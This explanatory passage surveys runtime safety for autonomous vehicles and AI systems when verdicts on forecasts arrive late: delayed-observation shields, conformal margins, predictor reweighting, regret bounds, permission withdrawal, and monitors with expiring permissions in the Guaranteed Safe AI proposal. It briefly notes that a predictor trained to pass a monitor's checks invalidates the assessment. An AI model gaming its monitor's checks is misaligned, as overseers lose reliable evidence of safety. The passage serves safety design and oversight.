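A *shield* is a program that replaces unsafe actions with safe ones. Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues compute shields by treating driving as a game against the other road users (*Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, 2023). The shield permits an action only if the car can stay safe afterwards, whatever the others do.

If observations arrive late, the shield has only an old state and the list of actions the car has taken since, so it must allow only actions that are safe in every possible current state. In the team's model, a pedestrian can move 1 metre in each half-second step, so after a three-step delay the pedestrian may be up to 3 metres from the observed position.

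The team tested shields in the CARLA driving simulator with a deliberately reckless driving program. The shields prevented every collision, but longer delays made the car brake earlier. The car also braked and released several times on the same approach, because the worst case often did not happen. Computing the pedestrian shield, which is done before the drive, took 0.8 seconds without a delay and 119 seconds with a three-step delay.

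*Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis that includes this method, defines the *controllability* of a state as the longest delay under which the state still counts as safe. A planner could use the current state's controllability as the deadline for a verdict. If the verdict will arrive later than that, the car must act without it.

### Wider margins and shorter horizons

Late verdicts can change how much the planner relies on later forecasts. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) uses adaptive conformal inference to set a separate radius for each forecast horizon. The planner must stay at least that far from each forecast position, so it leaves more room after a series of misses. The safety guarantee applies only to one-step forecasts, holds only on average over time, and requires that the planner always find a plan.

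In simulations of a drone dodging a frisbee, with a permitted failure probability of 2.5 per cent, the drone passed the frisbee at just over half the distance with the adaptive method that it kept with a standard Kalman filter. But the planner found no feasible plan in 16 per cent of runs with the adaptive method, against 3 per cent with the filter. If those runs count as failures, the adaptive method succeeded 83 per cent of the time and the filter 97 per cent. Dixit and colleagues attribute the planning failures to sudden jumps in the margins and suggest adding a backup controller.

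A planner can also ignore the later part of each forecast. If late verdicts show that forecasts are reliable for only 2 seconds, the car should be able to stop within 2 seconds. With the braking rate and reaction time above, that means a top speed of (2 − 0.3) × 5 = 8.5 metres per second. If forecasts are reliable for 3 seconds, the limit rises to 13.5 metres per second, which is still slightly below the car's speed of 15.

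### Reweighting predictors

A car with several predictors can shift its trust towards the one with the better record. Veer, Sharma and Pavone (2023), in *Multi-Predictor Fusion*, combine a learned predictor with one that assumes drivers follow a short list of traffic rules. Each supplies a share of the final 20 paths, and the shares change after each outcome:

new odds = (old odds × likelihood ratio)^η,

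where the likelihood ratio measures how much better one predictor matched the outcome. The program then moves the shares 2 per cent of the way back to an even split, in case the driver changes behaviour.

With the team's setting of η = 0.1, the shares barely move. Even if one predictor matches every outcome ten times better than the other, its share settles at about 56 per cent. The average displacement errors, in metres, are accordingly close to those of a fixed even split, which would equal the average of the two predictors:

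| Dataset | Learned | Rule-based | Even split | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan | 2.38 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 1.94 |
| nuScenes | 2.40 | 1.82 | 2.11 | 2.09 |
| Lyft | 2.78 | 2.36 | 2.57 | 2.55 |

On nuPlan and nuScenes, the combination had a much smaller error for the best of its 20 paths than either predictor had, probably because two different predictors cover more possibilities. The experiment is therefore clearer evidence for using both predictors than for reweighting them. Veer and colleagues also left for future work any tests in which the forecasts control a car.

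The program updates the shares half a second after each forecast instead of waiting the full 4 seconds that the forecast covers. However, a predictor that is accurate half a second ahead may be inaccurate 4 seconds ahead.

Waiting for the full horizon has a measurable cost. Online learning theory measures it by *regret*, the learner's total loss minus that of the single predictor that turns out to be best. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, handle delays by giving each interleaved sequence of forecasts its own copy of a learning method, the same split that El Halabi and Brandt use for conformal regions. If the method's regret over n forecasts is at most f(n) without a delay, it is at most

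(d + 1) × f(n / (d + 1))

with one, where d is the number of earlier outcomes still missing when the learner chooses.

For two predictors with losses between 0 and 1, a standard method has a regret limit of f(n) ≈ 0.59√n. Without delay, the regret over 3,000 forecasts, or five minutes in the running example, is at most 32, which is 0.011 per forecast. With the 3-second delay, 29 outcomes are missing at each choice, so 30 copies of the method handle 100 forecasts each. The limit rises to 30 × 0.59 × √100 ≈ 177, or 0.059 per forecast.

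In the worst case, this extra regret is unavoidable. If the traffic changes every 30 steps, each outcome arrives just too late to help. If outcomes are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the delay only adds regret that depends on the number of missing outcomes. Real traffic is probably somewhere in between. *Exploiting Curvature in Online Convex Optimization with Delayed Feedback* (2025) shows that regret can grow as slowly as the logarithm of n for certain curved losses, including squared error within a bounded range.

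Low regret means only that the learner does nearly as well as the best available predictor, so if both predictors fail in snow, the car needs a different response.

### Withdrawing permissions

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, recommends separating a model's ability to propose actions from the authority to carry them out. An engineer can then restrict a system without changing its model, for example by lowering its speed, disabling one skill or requiring supervision. The survey asks engineers to specify five things for every condition they monitor. In the running example, these could be:

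- **Assumption:** the predictor misses at most 10 per cent of the time.
- **Signal:** late verdicts, ten times a second.
- **Threshold:** the combined e-value for the 30 overlapping sequences reaches 185.
- **Response and deadline:** slow to 8.5 metres per second within five seconds.
- **Responsibility:** a named safety engineer decides when to lift the limit.

The right restriction depends on the machine, because an immediate stop can be dangerous for a robot that is balancing or supporting a person. The survey also advises against restoring a permission until the fault is resolved and someone has reauthorized it. A run of good forecasts at the lower speed is a weak reason to restore the permission, since slower driving may change how other road users behave.

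### Retraining and renewed assurance

Late outcomes can become training data, but an engineer should first find out what caused each alarm. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) sorts the violations found during testing into false alarms caused by a poor specification and real hazards that the AI missed. Retraining the predictor on false alarms could make it worse. Wang and colleagues treat feedback and updating as a separate stage in their safety analysis, partly because errors can persist through updates.

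A retrained predictor needs to be assured again because the old evidence describes the old predictor's residuals, which are not exchangeable with the new ones. The engineer cannot recalibrate on the training data either, since the predictor has already learned from those outcomes and its residuals on them will probably be smaller than its residuals on new data.

The simplest option is to collect new runs, such as the 59 calculated earlier for 95 per cent coverage. Any e-value test must also restart at 1. If the engineer trained the predictor to pass the monitor's checks, the new assessment needs different checks.

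*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* adds that a better average score does not by itself justify deploying an update. Retraining on snow might reduce the overall miss rate while increasing it at junctions. The survey also lists sensor recalibration, firmware updates and new operating areas among the changes that can invalidate earlier evidence. It recommends repeating only the tests that a change affects, so a minor update does not require a full reassessment.

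### What a reviewer needs to see

If a log contains only final verdicts, a reviewer cannot tell what information the planner had when it acted. The table shows a fuller record for the earlier forecast that a car would be 60 metres along its lane. Here, the driver accelerates hard after the monitor refutes the forecast.

| Record | Example |
|---|---|
| Forecast as issued | 60 m, with a tolerance of 2 m |
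| Predictor version | 4.1 |
| Issue time and due time | 0.0 s and 3.0 s |
| Assumption | Speed always between 0 and 20 m/s |
| Early verdict | Refuted at 0.3 s, with the car at 3.75 m |
| Margin of that verdict | Wrong if the car averages 20.1 m/s from then on |
| Planner's response | Stopped using the forecast |
| Assumption broken | 1.7 s |
| Late verdict | Confirmed at 3.0 s, with the car at 59 m |

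The monitor must save each forecast when it is issued, because the predictor replaces it a tenth of a second later and a newer version of the model may not reproduce it. If drivers often overturn early refutations by exceeding the assumed limit of 20 metres per second, the engineer should raise that limit.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*, recommend linking each incident to the action taken, how others responded, which assumptions failed and whether the system recovered. They also want these records to be open to revision, because a new sensor or traffic rule may make old experience misleading. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends recording near misses as well as accidents, and warns that a lack of recorded harm may be due to limited use, incomplete reporting or luck. Both papers support this advice with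 argument.

### Acting on an inconclusive verdict

The strictest policy is to reject every forecast that the monitor has not confirmed. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) proves that a guard that never accepts a bad case can accept an event only if it would be acceptable in every world that fits the observations. Such a guard also rejects harmless cases. In the earlier example, the monitor could not confirm a single-position forecast until 0.2 seconds before its due time, so under this policy the planner could hardly ever use such a forecast.

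The alternative is to compare costs. Let p be the probability that the forecast is dangerously wrong, M the harm that a response would prevent, and C the cost of responding unnecessarily. Responding is better on average if p × M is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means that p exceeds C / (C + M). The costs in this table are hypothetical:

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Respond if p exceeds |
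|---|---|---|---|
| Ease off the accelerator | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Pull over and end the trip | 50 | 1,000 | 4.8% |
| Emergency stop with a lorry close behind | 200 | 1,000 | 16.7% |

In the test by Farid and colleagues, about 29 per cent of the best detector's alarms were correct, enough to justify any of these responses that could still prevent the harm. Of the forecasts that raised no alarm, about 0.3 per cent were harmful. That is above the threshold that justifies easing off, so on these figures the car should drive more slowly all the time.

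Waiting for better evidence makes sense only while a response would still work. In the opening example, the car can wait up to 1.2 seconds. After that, waiting amounts to accepting the forecast.

Sometimes the system can use the wait to learn more. Ma and colleagues suggest that a car turning left across traffic could creep forward to see past an obstruction. For software agents, Zhang and colleagues propose running their 17-millisecond check on every step and calling a slower, more expensive judge only when that check flags a problem.

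### Guaranteed safe AI

The largest role for such monitors appears in a proposal by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They want developers to prove that an AI system meets a safety specification according to a world model. The proof fails to protect anyone if the world model is wrong, so they suggest three safeguards during operation:

- A monitor looks for signs that the world model is inaccurate, and the system disables the AI if it finds any.
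- A trustworthy backup takes over where switching off would be dangerous, as in a moving car.
- Permission to operate expires after a fixed time unless the system passes verification again.

An example in the paper shows why expiry helps. If the probability that the world model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a proven safety property holds for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, that bound is 97 per cent for 30 steps but only 5 per cent for 3,000.

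Critics may object that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. They also argue that if an AI could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, this would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. But such a model could exist inside the AI in a form that nobody can verify, which weakens this argument.

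People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both accurate and interpretable, and suggest allowing a set of possible behaviours instead. As with the reachable interval for a car, the more behaviours the model allows, the fewer claims anyone can prove.

Ma and colleagues raise the problem of a model that has no representation of something in the scene, such as a pedestrian behind a parked van. Calibrating the model's probabilities will not add the pedestrian. A monitor may notice the mismatch once the pedestrian appears, but the vehicle may not have time to stop. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) also calls for world models that can detect and correct deviations. Like *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, it sets out a research programme and does not test a complete system.

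The time budget is hardest to meet for the most ambitious applications. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of an AI that designs interventions to stabilise the climate. The verdict on a forecast for 2060 would not arrive until 2060, when the intervention might be impossible to undo. Until then, a monitor could check only the forecasts for earlier years, and a model could pass all of those checks and still be wrong about 2060.
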